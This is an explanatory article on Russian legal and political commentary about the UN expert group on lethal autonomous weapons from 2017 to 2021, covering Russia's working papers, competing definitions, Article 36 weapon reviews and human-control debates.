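# Russian Scholarly Commentary on the UN Expert Group on Autonomous Weapons, 2017–2021

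## The expert group, Russia's official position and the Russian authors

An autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without further human action. Diplomats call such weapons "lethal autonomous weapons systems" (LAWS) but still disagree about exactly what the term covers. From 2017 to 2021, a group of government experts met in Geneva to discuss these weapons, and above all whether states should write a new treaty on them. Russia opposed a treaty throughout. Over the same years, Russian lawyers, political scientists and arms-control specialists wrote about the talks in university journals, think-tank publications and the press. Some worked for the Foreign Ministry or taught at its university, while others had no post at either, and they disagreed with one another on the central legal question.

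### The Convention and the expert group

The talks are held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (the Convention), a 1980 treaty with a general framework and protocols that each ban or restrict one kind of weapon. The protocols cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby-traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosives left behind after a war. According to the United Nations' *Final Document of the Fifth Review Conference* (2016), the Convention then had 123 parties. States banned blinding lasers in 1995, before any confirmed use, and campaigners hoped they would do the same with autonomous weapons. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental groups that wants a treaty, pointed out in *Formal talks should lead to killer robots ban* that earlier expert groups had led to new protocols.

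Governments first discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention at informal meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016. The chairs reported on these meetings under their own responsibility, so the reports did not commit any government. In December 2016 the Fifth Review Conference set up an "open-ended" Group of Governmental Experts (the expert group, or GGE), chaired by Ambassador Amandeep Singh Gill of India.

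The group's name is slightly misleading. Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin explain in *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems* that "open-ended" refers to membership, meaning that every party could attend, as could observer states, international organisations and non-governmental groups. The members were national delegations, with specialists among them. Their mandate was to "explore and agree on possible recommendations" rather than to negotiate. States had deliberately left it broad because, after three years of informal talks, they still held very different views of what the problem was.

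The expert group also had to conduct its work and adopt its final text by consensus, according to the United Nations' *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018). Consensus here means that no delegation objects, so one government could block a recommendation that all the others wanted.

The group first met on 13–17 November 2017. According to Digital Watch's *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems concludes first meeting*, it concluded that international humanitarian law (the rules on how parties may fight an armed conflict) applies fully to all weapons, including autonomous ones. The group held two sessions in 2018. In April, the Russian professor Viacheslav Pshikhopov of the Southern Federal University spoke on one of the expert panels, and in August the delegations agreed on ten "possible guiding principles". In 2019 they dropped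 the word "possible" and added an eleventh principle, and the parties to the Convention adopted the full list that November.

The first principle, already agreed in 2017, is that humanitarian law applies. People must keep responsibility for decisions to use weapons, since accountability cannot pass to a machine, and such systems must operate within a responsible chain of human command. Under the principle added in 2019, interaction between people and machines should ensure that any use of the weapon is lawful, and how much interaction this takes depends on the setting and the weapon. States must check whether a new weapon is legal, assess risks during design and testing, and consider the dangers of hacking, proliferation and acquisition by terrorists. They should also consider how the technology might help armies obey the law. They should not describe the machines as if they were human or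 hamper peaceful uses of autonomy. The last principle is that the Convention is an appropriate framework for the subject.

These eleven points do not settle whether the existing law is enough, so governments that wanted a treaty and governments that did not both accepted them.

The pandemic then disrupted the calendar. Russia raised procedural objections to the session planned for 2020 and suggested postponing it until 2021, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Diplomatic talks re-convene*. The session went ahead in September without a Russian delegation. Human Rights Watch (2021) reports that Russia afterwards objected to the session's hybrid format and insisted that it had "no official status". The dispute contributed to the last-minute postponement of the Convention's annual meeting in November, and the parties did not agree on dates for 2021 until April of that year.

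The expert group met for twenty days between August and December 2021, more than in any earlier year. The meetings achieved little, according to Bruun's *Intergovernmental efforts to address the challenges posed by autonomous weapon systems*. The chair, Ambassador Marc Pecsteen de Buytswerve of Belgium, wanted the coming Review Conference to adopt a political declaration and a new mandate to work towards an "instrument" on the regulation of weapons systems. Russia wanted to renew the 2019 mandate unchanged. On 8 December the delegations agreed on a few minimal paragraphs with no recommendation about a future mandate, and the substance of the draft went into a chairperson's summary, which carries less weight.

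Accounts differ on who was to blame. Bruun reports that many delegations saw Russia's opposition as a significant obstacle. Stop Killer Robots' *GGE pushes decisions to critical Review Conference* (2021) blames a small group that included the United States, the United Kingdom and India as well as Russia. These accounts are broadly compatible. India, Turkey and the United States had also called the draft declaration premature, but Russia was the most prominent of the few states that rejected the chair's plan for a new mandate outright.

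The Sixth Review Conference, on 13–17 December 2021, ended in a compromise. According to the United Nations' *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022), the group was to continue, to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures", and could take the existing protocols as an example. It received no mandate to negotiate a treaty, and only ten days for 2022, although most delegations had wanted fifteen or twenty. Sixteen states, including Austria, Brazil, Germany and South Africa, complained in a joint statement, saying that governments should use a veto "responsibly and seldom".

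### Four rules of humanitarian law

Much of the Russian debate is about four rules in Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions on the protection of war victims.

The principle of distinction requires an attacker to tell combatants from civilians and military objectives from civilian objects, and to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack when the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. A machine that reliably recognises a tank solves part of the problem of distinction. If the tank is next to a school, someone or something still has to weigh the military value of destroying it against the expected harm to the children inside, which requires a different kind of judgement from recognising a target.

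Speakers drew different conclusions from these two rules at a round table described in *Unrecognized threats of military robots* (2017), by the PIR Center, a Moscow think tank on arms control. Song Xinping, a professor at the Xi'an Political Academy in China, argued that some autonomous systems would violate both. Andrei Grebenshchikov, a first secretary in the Russian Foreign Ministry's department for non-proliferation and arms control, argued that the same rules, together with the duty to take precautions, already limit how states may develop and use such systems, provided states observe them strictly.

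Under the Martens Clause, the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience protect people in war where no treaty provision applies. The clause is named after Fyodor Martens, a Russian delegate to the Hague Peace Conference of 1899, and first appeared in the preamble to one of that conference's conventions. Opponents of autonomous weapons can use it to turn a moral objection into a legal prohibition without a new treaty. Human Rights Watch used it this way in the expert group in 2019, arguing that the weapons would be incompatible with the clause.

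Article 36 of the protocol requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether using it would break international law in some or all circumstances. Each state carries out this review itself. According to Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin, Austria objected in 2019 that such national procedures therefore do nothing to develop international standards.

### Russia's working paper of September 2021

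On 27 September 2021, during the second of that year's three sessions, Russia submitted an eighteen-paragraph working paper, *Considerations for the report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2021). It covers all the main disputes of the preceding five years, so it is convenient for comparing the Russian authors' views with Russia's official position.

Russia starts from the agreed point that humanitarian law applies to every weapon. It adds that existing regulation is sufficient for autonomous weapons and needs no modernising. It therefore opposes a legally binding instrument. It also opposes a moratorium on developing and using the weapons or on the technologies behind them, and considers talks on rules of conduct premature. It proposes instead that the group analyse how existing law applies.

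Every delegation had accepted that the law applies, but they disagreed about whether it is sufficient, and Russia's position depends on the claim that it is. Russia supports this claim mainly by citing the benefits of autonomy. The delegation wrote that autonomy can reduce harm caused by an operator's errors, mental state or personal values, and can make accidental attacks on civilians less likely. It addressed the Martens Clause briefly, saying that humanity, public conscience and human rights cannot be the "absolute and sole sufficient condition" for banning a weapon.

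Russia held that the discussion should cover only fully autonomous systems, and that existing highly autonomous systems should not form a special category in need of urgent restriction. Under this position, new rules would not apply to weapons that armies already have. Russia also wrote that further progress would be difficult until the group agreed on what an autonomous weapon is.

Russia says it is committed to keeping people in control of autonomous weapons, however advanced, but wants each state to choose its own forms and methods of control. It notes that direct operation is not the only effective method. It rejects the phrase "meaningful human control", the proposed standard that people must keep a substantial role in decisions to use force, because it considers the phrase generally irrelevant to law and likely to politicise the talks. Russia places responsibility for a weapon's use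 on the official who sets its task and orders its use.

In one paragraph that fits a little awkwardly with the rest, Russia accepts that limits on an autonomous weapon's tasks, targets, duration of use and area could make it more predictable and so help compliance with the law. According to Human Rights Watch, states at the September 2020 session, which Russia did not attend, had included limits of time and place among the elements of human control. On this point, Russia objected to the label "human control" and to any binding duty much more than to the limits themselves.

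The remaining paragraphs concern procedure. Russia states that it complies with Article 36 through its own nationwide system, and it calls a universal mandatory review mechanism unnecessary. It would prefer that more states join Additional Protocol I, which the United States, for example, has never ratified. It considers the Convention the best forum for the discussions and believes that moving them elsewhere would be counterproductive. Keeping them there would also preserve the consensus rule.

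Other states shared part of Russia's position. Bruun lists Australia, France, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Turkey, the United Kingdom and the United States among those that warned, in varying degrees, against regulating too early. But the United States was promoting a non-binding code of conduct, and Russia considered even that premature. Yet on 29 September, two days after the date of Russia's paper, its delegation expressed support for non-binding texts such as a manual or a compendium.

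### The authors and their outlets

Ekaterina Lapikhina was the author closest to the state. She had worked in the Foreign Ministry's Legal Department since 2002 and took part in the expert group as a member of the Russian delegation, according to the biographies in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Military Application of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the programme of a Moscow round table held by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). In 2021 she published *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems and International Law* in the *Moscow Journal of International Law* with Dmitry Ivanov and Anastasia Korzhenyak of the Moscow State Institute of International Relations (MGIMO), the ministry's own university. The article's conclusions are close to those of the working paper, but the journal received the manuscript in May and approved it in August, before Russia submitted that paper. The similarity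 therefore probably comes from older official texts, including a Russian working paper of March 2019 that the article cites.

Vadim Kozyulin is harder to classify. According to his PIR Center staff profile, *Kozyulin, Vadim B*, he graduated from MGIMO, worked in the Soviet and then the Russian Foreign Ministry and at the newspaper *Moscow News*, and was on the PIR Center's staff from 1994 to 2021. In 2021 he became a consultant there, and by that December he headed a research centre at the Foreign Ministry's Diplomatic Academy. He also sat on an expert council on humanitarian law at the State Duma, the lower house of parliament, and took part in the International Panel on the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons, a group of scientists from several countries. He wrote most of his work from these years at a think tank and only the last of it at a state academy, so the date of a text matters. Kozyulin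 moderated the round table at which Grebenshchikov spoke, and Mary Wareham, coordinator of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, was on the panel. The PIR Center's journal, *Security Index*, published the round table.

Specialists at IMEMO, the Institute of World Economy and International Relations of the Russian Academy of Sciences, came to the subject from nuclear arms control. Dmitry Stefanovich, a research fellow there, worked on artificial intelligence and strategic weapons. He was also an expert at the Russian International Affairs Council, a foreign-policy think tank. Its website published part of the debate, including a March 2020 interview with the British roboticist Noel Sharkey, a leading critic of autonomous weapons.

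Military lawyers had their own journals. Sergey Kocheshev, editor-in-chief of the *Military Law Journal*, was a reserve colonel of justice and a former head of the Ground Forces' legal service. He also advised the general director of Vega, a radio-engineering corporation. Kocheshev, Stefanovich, Kozyulin and Lapikhina were all on the programme of the ICRC round table on 9 December 2021, the day after the expert group's last session closed in Geneva with almost nothing agreed.

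Anastasiya Lipova, a doctoral candidate at Moscow State University, stood further from the ministry. Her survey of the debate, *Машина против человека* ("Man against machine"; Lipova 2021), appeared in the university's bulletin of world politics. It draws on scholarship and news reports, including one by RIA Novosti in which the defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, spoke of Russian robots able to fight on their own. Lipova writes that Russian and foreign experts agree that present humanitarian law cannot adequately deal with autonomous weapons. This overstates the agreement, since Ivanov and Korzhenyak, writing with Lapikhina in the same year, found no sign that new binding rules were necessary.

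## What counts as an autonomous weapon

Ivanov, Korzhenyak and Lapikhina gave three reasons for holding back from a binding agreement: no prototypes of the weapons exist, states cannot easily define them, and the technology has both military and civilian uses. The first two reasons depend on what the term "autonomous weapon" covers. Armies have had such weapons for decades under some definitions, but there may be none under the definition Russia prefers.

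### The argument from definition

The authors start from the premise that no true autonomous weapon is yet in operation. They distinguish "fully autonomous" systems from "highly automated" ones and place the weapons armies now use in the second group.

They then object to definitions by function, which identify an autonomous weapon by its ability to select and attack targets, because these would include systems already in service, such as the German armed forces' Patriot air defence system and the Israeli Harpy, which attacks radar stations. They also think such a definition would imply that only humans should select targets and give the order to fire, although machines do this better in some conditions. This second objection is weak because a definition determines which weapons are under discussion, and states could define a weapon by these functions and still permit it.

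Finally, they argue that the talks remain speculative without an agreed definition. Some states count semi-autonomous systems as autonomous weapons and conclude that such weapons are already widespread, while others think real autonomous weapons do not exist yet. If each state keeps its own definition, governments may sort weapons into "good" and "bad" according to political preference.

Much of this comes from official texts. The sentences on how states disagree match a 2018 Russian working paper almost word for word, although the authors cite an academic article for them. The warning about "good" and "bad" weapons also appears in *Talking Points* (Vorontsov 2020), a speech that Vorontsov, a Russian Foreign Ministry official, gave at a seminar in Rio de Janeiro. He thought the lack of a common definition would lead to this sorting, whereas Russia had warned in 2018 that attempts to write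 one might do so. Both could be true, but together they allow a government to raise the same objection whether or not the group writes a definition.

### How Russia's definition changed

Russia submitted its first paper to the expert group in November 2017. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2017 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists it beside papers on the same subject from Belgium ("Towards a definition") and the United States ("Characteristics"). In long passages quoted in Defense One's *Russia to the United Nations* (2017), Russia called the "lack of working samples" the main problem in the discussion and described autonomous weapons as a wide and complex class, understood only approximately.

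The first session did little to improve that understanding. Participants told Defense One that the chair had let the week turn into a general discussion of artificial intelligence and had stopped delegates who tried to return to definitions. One participant agreed, anonymously, that the lack of progress served Russia's interests. If these accounts are right, the group lacked a definition partly because of how the chair ran the meeting.

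In April 2018 Russia submitted *Russia's Approaches to the Elaboration of a Working Definition and Basic Functions* (2018), which included a definition from the Defence Ministry: an unmanned piece of equipment "that is not a munition" and that does military or supporting work autonomously, by remote control, or through a combination of the two. Read literally, this covers an ordinary armed drone with a pilot on the ground. Yet in the same paper Russia opposed any discussion of drones, because it regarded them as existing systems with a high degree of autonomy. The ministry probably wanted a label for military robots in general, and Russia offered the definition only as an example, but it is a strange one for talks about weapons that work without people.

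By 2021 the definition no longer mentioned remote control. The version Ivanov and Korzhenyak give covers unmanned technical means, other than ammunition, that perform military and support tasks "without any operator involvement". PIR Center's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems in the Context of Multinational Disarmament* (2024) calls this a revised definition, and Russia used nearly the same words in its 2024 submission to the UN Secretary-General.

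Ivanov and Korzhenyak also write that the expert group's mandate limits the talks to fully autonomous systems. This is narrower than their own summary of the mandate, which refers to "emerging technologies in the area of" autonomous weapons. Russia itself said only, in its working paper of September 2021, that the talks *should* have this limit.

The words "without any operator involvement" are hard to reconcile with the rest of Russia's position. In the 2024 submission, Russia recommended that operators continuously monitor autonomous weapons and be able to end a mission in an emergency. But a weapon with such an operator would not meet Russia's definition unless "involvement" means more than watching and being ready to step in, and Russia does not explain what it means. In the 2018 paper, Russia also wrote that no autonomous system can function "without a human behind it", since people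 set the algorithms. The definition must therefore ignore programmers and commanders, because otherwise no machine could meet it.

### Four weapons under three definitions

The Red Cross defines an autonomous weapon as any weapon system "with autonomy in its critical functions", meaning that it can select and attack targets without human intervention. Lawand, the head of the organisation's arms unit, explained at the Rio seminar that the weapon triggers a strike itself when its sensors detect something that matches a general "target profile". The commander who switches it on may know what type of target it will hit, but not exactly which one, when or where.

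The American definition comes from a 2012 Defense Department directive. As Lipova quotes it, an autonomous weapon can, once activated, select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Under both definitions, a weapon is autonomous if the machine rather than a person chooses the specific target, regardless of how intelligent the machine is or whether it is a munition.

The table shows whether four weapons meet these two definitions and Russia's later, narrow definition. The answer sometimes depends on how an army uses the weapon, so the Patriot and the SGR-A1 each appear twice.

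| Weapon and how it operates | Red Cross | United States | Russia (narrow) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patriot, engaging by itself under a crew's supervision | In | In | Out: the crew is involved |
| Patriot, crew approves each engagement | Out | Out | Out |
| Harpy, after launch | In | In | Out: it is a munition |
| SGR-A1, operator confirms each shot | Out | Out | Out |
| SGR-A1, if it fired without confirmation | In | In | In |
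| Remotely piloted drone | Out | Out | Out |

Patriot is an air defence system that fires interceptors at aircraft and missiles. It can select and engage an incoming missile by itself, although the crew can still stop it. Because the system selects the target, the Red Cross lists air defence systems among existing weapons with some autonomy in their critical functions. At least on the strict reading, Russia's definition excludes Patriot because a supervising crew is a form of operator involvement.

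The SGR-A1 is a sentry gun that helps South Korean troops guard the demilitarised zone. According to Lipova, it can recognise an intruder, aim and shoot, but an operator confirms that the shot is necessary. It therefore falls outside all three definitions. Without this confirmation, it would meet all three, including Russia's, since it is unmanned and is not a munition. Lipova classes it as a weapon that a person merely oversees, and Patriot as one that needs a person to take part in the decision. Her description of the SGR-A1 fits the second class better.

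Neither the Red Cross nor the American definition includes remotely piloted drones, because a pilot chooses the targets and fires the weapons. Of the definitions discussed here, only the Russian Defence Ministry's 2018 wording includes them. Ivanov and Korzhenyak warn that under vague definitions any remotely controlled vehicle might count as an autonomous combat robot, but this is not true of the Red Cross and American definitions.

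### Loitering munitions

The Harpy is a loitering munition, a flying weapon with a built-in warhead that waits over an area and then crashes into its target. According to Lawand, the user of such a weapon generally sets a search area, and the weapon attacks targets such as radar installations only within that area. If it finds no target, it returns to base or destroys itself. The Harpy has no crew, and after launch it can find and attack a radar without an operator. It meets every part of Russia's narrow definition except the exclusion of ammunition.

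It is not clear that Russia had loitering munitions in mind. The 2018 paper lists what the Defence Ministry's definitions leave out: unguided munitions, munitions that an operator controls (by laser or wire, for example), mines and unexploded ordnance. The list does not mention munitions that find their own targets, but the words "not a munition" exclude them anyway. The obvious reason to leave out mines and unexploded ordnance is that the Convention's protocols already cover them, whereas no protocol deals specifically with loitering munitions.

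The exclusion produces odd results when two unmanned aircraft have the same sensors and the same software for choosing targets, but one drops a bomb and flies home while the other carries its warhead into the target. Only the first could be an autonomous weapon under Russia's definition, although both select targets in the same way and pose the same danger to the people below. The exclusion also protects the authors' first premise, because without it the Harpy would be an existing autonomous weapon even under Russia's definition.

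### The claim that no such weapons exist

Few governments shared the premise that autonomous weapons did not exist. Reaching Critical Will, which monitors disarmament talks, reported that only "a small group of states" held this view in the April 2018 debate.

Russia said that autonomous weapons did not exist, but participants in the 2017 session pointed out to Defense One that Kalashnikov was already marketing weapons with autonomous targeting and firing. This marketing is poor evidence that the weapons worked as described. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, found Russia's position incongruous because its companies seemed to be racing to develop such weapons. Samuel Bendett, an American specialist on the Russian military, was more sympathetic and thought that Russian officials were unsure how such robots would work in battle.

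Shoigu's remark about robots able to fight on their own is harder to dismiss because he was the defence minister. Lipova quotes him as saying that these were "not just experimental samples". He said this in May 2021, the same month the *Moscow Journal of International Law* received Ivanov and Korzhenyak's article. Lipova nevertheless agrees with Ivanov and Korzhenyak that fully autonomous weapons are still in development.

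RUSSTRAT's *Moscow is not on the side of killer robots*, a Russian commentary from December 2021, reports that supporters of a ban cited a March 2020 incident in the Libyan war. The weapon was the Turkish Kargu-2, a loitering munition, so the narrow definition would exclude it regardless of how it chose its targets. The premise has since become harder to defend. Creutz (2026), in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems*, describes the wars in Ukraine and Gaza as testing grounds for such weapons.

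The claim is roughly right if "autonomous weapon" means a machine, other than a munition, that fights with no operator, but it is wrong under the Red Cross definition. New battlefield evidence will not settle the matter while governments mean different things by the term.

### Whether a definition must come first

Ivanov and Korzhenyak want states to develop a common definition, but they also see the difficulty of defining the weapons as a reason against a treaty. These positions are compatible if the difficulty is temporary, because states should then agree on a definition before deciding what to do about the weapons. A binding ban also needs clearer limits than a discussion does, because governments have to know which of their weapons it makes illegal.

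Russia set conditions for a definition that make agreement unlikely. In the 2018 paper, it wanted a definition that scientists, engineers, soldiers, lawyers and ethicists would all understand in the same way, and that would allow for future technology without hampering research. The definition should also describe the types of weapon it covers and the conditions for producing, testing and using them. These details are hard to specify because, according to the same paper, such weapons do not yet exist. Under the consensus rule, Russia could reject any definition that did not meet its conditions.

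A treaty based on the definition that Russia and the three authors already favor would not affect Patriot, the Harpy or piloted drones. Their complaint about systems already in service would therefore not apply, and they would need other reasons to oppose such a treaty.

Those who wanted new rules replied that states could start from functions or from human control. Docherty, who teaches law at Harvard, proposed a treaty that would cover all systems that select and engage targets using sensors but ban only some of them. The others would remain legal as long as people kept meaningful control over them. This answers the worry about existing weapons, because a weapon could meet the definition and still be legal. Hajnoczi, the Austrian Foreign Ministry's director for disarmament, wanted states to agree on the minimum acceptable level of human control, which they could do without deciding where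 automation ends and autonomy begins.

Ivanov and Korzhenyak ask how lawyers could distinguish "autonomous" from "highly automated" weapons, and they present this as a problem for the functional approach. Russia's definition depends on that distinction, but a functional definition does not, since it includes both kinds if they choose their own targets. PIR Center, which generally supports Moscow's position, acknowledges that many experts see no clear technical difference between the two.

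Governments that started from functions did not necessarily support a treaty either. The United States opposed a treaty, but in *US Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020) it proposed clarifying the law by examining how armed forces had already used autonomous functions. By then, the expert group had agreed on eleven principles without defining the weapons.

### Russian authors outside the official definition

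Kozyulin held that confused terminology makes a ban very hard to achieve. A supporter of a ban could accept this judgement, since it concerns practical prospects.

N. A. Sinyaeva, another Russian researcher, departed from Moscow's approach. In a 2021 work that Lipova quotes, she defined an autonomous weapon as any weapon system with autonomy in its critical functions, one that can select and attack targets without human intervention. Russia had objected to this kind of definition in 2018. Lipova considers Sinyaeva's wording apt and credits her with formulating it, but it is almost word for word the Red Cross definition. Lipova may have missed this because she quotes a different Red Cross text, about weapons that operate outside strict limits of time and place.

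Sinyaeva defined autonomous weapons by function, so the Harpy counts as one, as does Patriot when it engages targets by itself. Her definition therefore contradicts the claim that no such weapons exist. It does not show that she wanted a treaty, since the United States also defined the weapons by function and opposed a treaty.

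## Whether existing humanitarian law is enough

The expert group agreed in 2017 that humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons, and added in its report that states remain responsible for any new weapon they deploy, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on LAWS finalises report*. The group never agreed that existing law is enough and that states need not add to it, though writers on autonomous weapons often merge this claim with the claim that the law applies.

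Moyes (2019), writing for the British campaign group Article 36, thought the agreed principle added nothing because humanitarian law obviously governs any weapon in an armed conflict. He also objected that the wording sounds comprehensive, although this law applies only in certain settings. For example, human rights law would instead govern a police force that used such a weapon in peacetime. Lipova writes that the first session also affirmed key human rights, but the principle Moyes quotes mentions only humanitarian law.

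States may want a more specific rule for a weapon even when humanitarian law already applies to it, as they did when they banned blinding lasers in 1995. Ivanov and Korzhenyak reject the comparison with autonomous weapons because the laser protocol prohibits only one very specific use, causing permanent blindness, and not laser weapons as such. This is a fair point against a total ban on autonomous weapons, but it does little to show that general rules are enough, since states still wrote a special one for lasers.

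### The case for sufficiency

Ivanov and Korzhenyak, writing with Lapikhina, keep the two claims apart and side with the states that think the law suffices.

Their argument starts with rules that apply to any weapon. Humanitarian law protects civilians and forbids superfluous injury and severe, lasting damage to the environment. Article 35 of Additional Protocol I adds that the right to choose methods and means of warfare is not unlimited. If an army cannot use an autonomous weapon within these limits, its use is already illegal without a new treaty.

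The authors always place responsibility on a human being. They hold that international law already makes it possible to identify who is responsible for a war crime committed with a robot. They also think modern equipment may make this simpler, because it can record the whole process of using the robot. Such a record would help investigators reconstruct an attack, but it would not show whether the operator could have foreseen it, and criminal liability often depends on that.

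The article also gives two versions of who is responsible. In the body, it is the person who "operates or programs" the system. In the conclusions, it is the person who manages or programs it *and* gives the order to use it. An engineer who wrote the targeting software years earlier is responsible only under the first wording.

The remaining part of the case is human control, which Ivanov and Korzhenyak call a fundamental condition for using autonomous weapons lawfully. But they consider it almost impossible to develop universal criteria for how much control is enough, so they would leave its forms and methods to each state. This makes the condition hard to apply, because a government can declare that it has met a standard it chose for itself. They also ask, without answering, whether an algorithm that a developer wrote in advance counts as human control. If it does, every autonomous weapon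 is under human control, and the condition does not rule any of them out.

Kozyulin argued in November 2018, while he was still at the PIR Center, that existing international law already contained an exhaustive list of rules and restrictions. He called it "a mistake" to think that autonomous weapons had exposed gaps in the law that states must fill immediately. The relevant texts, in his view, included the Martens Clause and two human rights documents, the Universal Declaration of 1948 and the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which dates from 1966. Ivanov and Korzhenyak do not rely on either of the human rights documents.

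Kozyulin's support for the official position is less certain than this passage suggests. The word "immediately" allows for gaps in the law that could be filled later, although "exhaustive" does not. He then reports that international experts want more detailed rules because they fear governments will interpret their obligations in their own favour. He does not answer them and moves on with "Whatever the case may be".

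### How closely the article follows official texts

Russia submitted two relevant working papers before the article, one on definitions in April 2018 and *Potential opportunities and limitations of military uses of lethal autonomous weapons systems* in 2019. Its September 2021 paper came after the article.

| Point | Ivanov and Korzhenyak | Russian working papers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Changing the law | No sign that new binding rules are necessary | 2019: existing limits need no modernising or adapting |
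| Responsibility | Whoever manages or programs the weapon and orders its use | 2018: almost the same words |
| Forms of human control | Each state decides | 2018 and 2019: the same |
| Ability to intervene | No such requirement | 2019: an operator or a higher-level control system must be able to intervene |
| Humanitarian concerns | Not enough by themselves to justify a ban | September 2021: almost the same words |
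| Article 36 | Important, but without reporting or verification | 2019: a supplementary tool that needs no universal review mechanism |
| Arms transfers | Mandatory universal mechanisms are desirable | September 2021: export-control bodies should discuss compliance with existing obligations |

The authors credit Russia with the passage on the advantages of autonomy but give no source for the sentence on responsibility, which comes almost word for word from the 2018 paper.

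Some of the matching language appears in the article first. Neither of the earlier papers contains the sentence about humanitarian concerns or a long sentence requiring the weapons' technical characteristics to respect the principles in the Convention's preamble. Both sentences appear, with small changes, in the September 2021 paper. Russia may have used this wording in other statements, or Lapikhina, who sat on the delegation, may have contributed to both texts. Either way, the article is better evidence of the delegation's thinking in 2021 than of how independent lawyers judged the delegation's argument.

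In 2019 Russia wanted the control system of an autonomous weapon to allow intervention, including partial or complete deactivation. The authors also omit this safeguard, so on this point they ask less of states than Russia did. Russia's requirement was not very strict, though, because the "upper-level control system" that could intervene in place of an operator did not have to be a person.

### The problem with Article 36

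Ivanov and Korzhenyak cite Article 36 when they write that humanitarian law provides the necessary framework for developing and using autonomous weapons. The article matters to their case because it is the rule that applies before anyone fires the weapon. But they concede so much about Article 36 that the framework looks weak.

Before reviewing a weapon under Article 36, a state must decide whether the weapon is new. The authors point out that the article contains no criteria for distinguishing a new weapon from an old one that has been modernised several times. This is awkward for weapons that depend on software, because an update could change which targets a weapon accepts without changing its hardware, and each government would decide for itself whether that called for a new review.

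If the state carries out a review, it need not report the result. Outsiders cannot verify the research and development stages either, because states keep them strictly confidential. The paper adds that a state which acquires an obviously indiscriminate weapon has not yet broken the law, because the violation lies in the use. It describes the acquisition as only preparation for a violation or "an activity of a controversial nature".

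They also leave open whether the duty to review is part of customary law, which binds states regardless of the treaties they have joined. They note that the United States, Israel, India and Turkey have not ratified the protocol. Article 36 therefore does not oblige these countries to conduct reviews unless the duty is customary.

The authors seem unsure how much Article 36 can do. According to their English abstract, it offers "extremely limited opportunities" to prevent the creation of new weapons systems. The milder Russian abstract describes the article as generally worded and lacking reporting or verification. In the body of the paper, they find it "problematic to assess" whether the article can do enough.

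They argue that the real issue is national enforcement and the political will of states, which is a possible defence, since a rule can be adequate even though some governments break it. But they also think that no state will let outsiders control its military software, for reasons of national security. If so, only the government that built the weapon can enforce the rule, and it would have to do so against itself.

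Their treatment of the arms trade makes this harder to accept. They find the existing international mechanisms in that area ineffective because states apply them voluntarily, and they recommend mandatory universal ones. They also suggest that a transfer regime for autonomous weapons could be based on compliance with humanitarian law and with UN arms embargoes. They do not explain why good faith is enough for Article 36 reviews when it has failed for transfers. The reviews are compulsory for parties to the protocol, but without reporting or verification they depend on good faith in much the same way.

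Russia responded by citing its own nationwide review system, which, according to the 2019 paper, checks weapons at every stage of development and again during operation. This may well be true, but other governments cannot confirm it.

### Russian lawyers who wanted more than the existing law

*The Use of Autonomous Weapons from the Perspective of the Principles* (Dremliuga, 2020) contains some of the most detailed disagreement with the Russian government's position. It opposes a ban but calls on states to develop rules on how armies use these weapons and how people take part in their operation. Dremliuga, who taught at the Far Eastern Federal University in Vladivostok, disagreed with the government even though he had a grant from the state-funded Russian Foundation for Basic Research.

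Dremliuga tested the weapons against one legal principle at a time. He thought machines might distinguish soldiers from civilians better than people do, at least by appearance. But insurgents often wear no insignia, and an enemy can deceive image-recognition software. He cited an experiment in which a program correctly identified a photograph of a panda with 57.7% confidence. After researchers added noise invisible to the human eye, the program identified the animal as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. He concluded that each weapon needs its own assessment.

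Proportionality was harder, because no formula fixes how much harm to civilians is excessive. Dremliuga did not believe that the machines of 2020 could make this judgement alone. He proposed that a person set limits in advance, for instance by deciding whether to use the weapon in a densely populated area at all, and that the machine act within them. Russia accepted in September 2021 that such limits could help compliance with the law, but Dremliuga also wanted rules about them.

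Dremliuga's strongest point against relying on national reviews is that the weapons are opaque. Secrecy laws prevent outsiders from examining a weapon, and anyone who tries may be charged with espionage. Few people would understand the design even if a government published it, and some systems are so complex that their own developers cannot fully explain them. He therefore thought that even long testing in real combat could not rule out unpredictable behaviour. He also noted that the arms industry has no independent public oversight, so a weapon that its makers declare lawful may not be. Ivanov and Korzhenyak treat secrecy as a fact that any regulation must accept, while Dremliuga sees it as a reason to doubt such assurances.

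Petrova, Gaivoronskaya and Mamychev (2019) went further in *Deadly autonomous weapon*. They found no rule that directly prohibits fully autonomous weapons, but thought that using them violates the general principles of humanitarian law. They relied on the Martens Clause and on the International Court of Justice's 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, which they read as making any weapon that cannot distinguish combatants from civilians unlawful.

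The three Vladivostok authors argued that existing systems fail this test because an algorithm cannot recognise that a man with a gun is a civilian, or that the people around a target are hostages serving as human shields. They rejected a proposal to let robots fire only after being attacked, because mistakes could still kill civilians. Their account of proportionality is less reliable, since they confused it with the separate rule against unnecessary suffering. They observed that humanitarian law restricts the use of such weapons but not their creation, which is close to what Ivanov and Korzhenyak conceded about acquisition. They wanted an international ban on use in combat, with exceptions for work such as medical evacuation and mine clearance.

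Other critics published in journals of military law. Lipova summarises a 2020 article in which V. N. Plaksa argued that autonomous systems cannot tell civilians from combatants and therefore need constant human control, especially when they select targets. He said lawful use requires reliability, meaning that the weapon works as intended without breaking down, and predictability, meaning that people can be confident how it will act in different circumstances. A weapon could work reliably for years and still react to an unfamiliar situation, such as a column of refugees on a military road, in a way that nobody foresaw.

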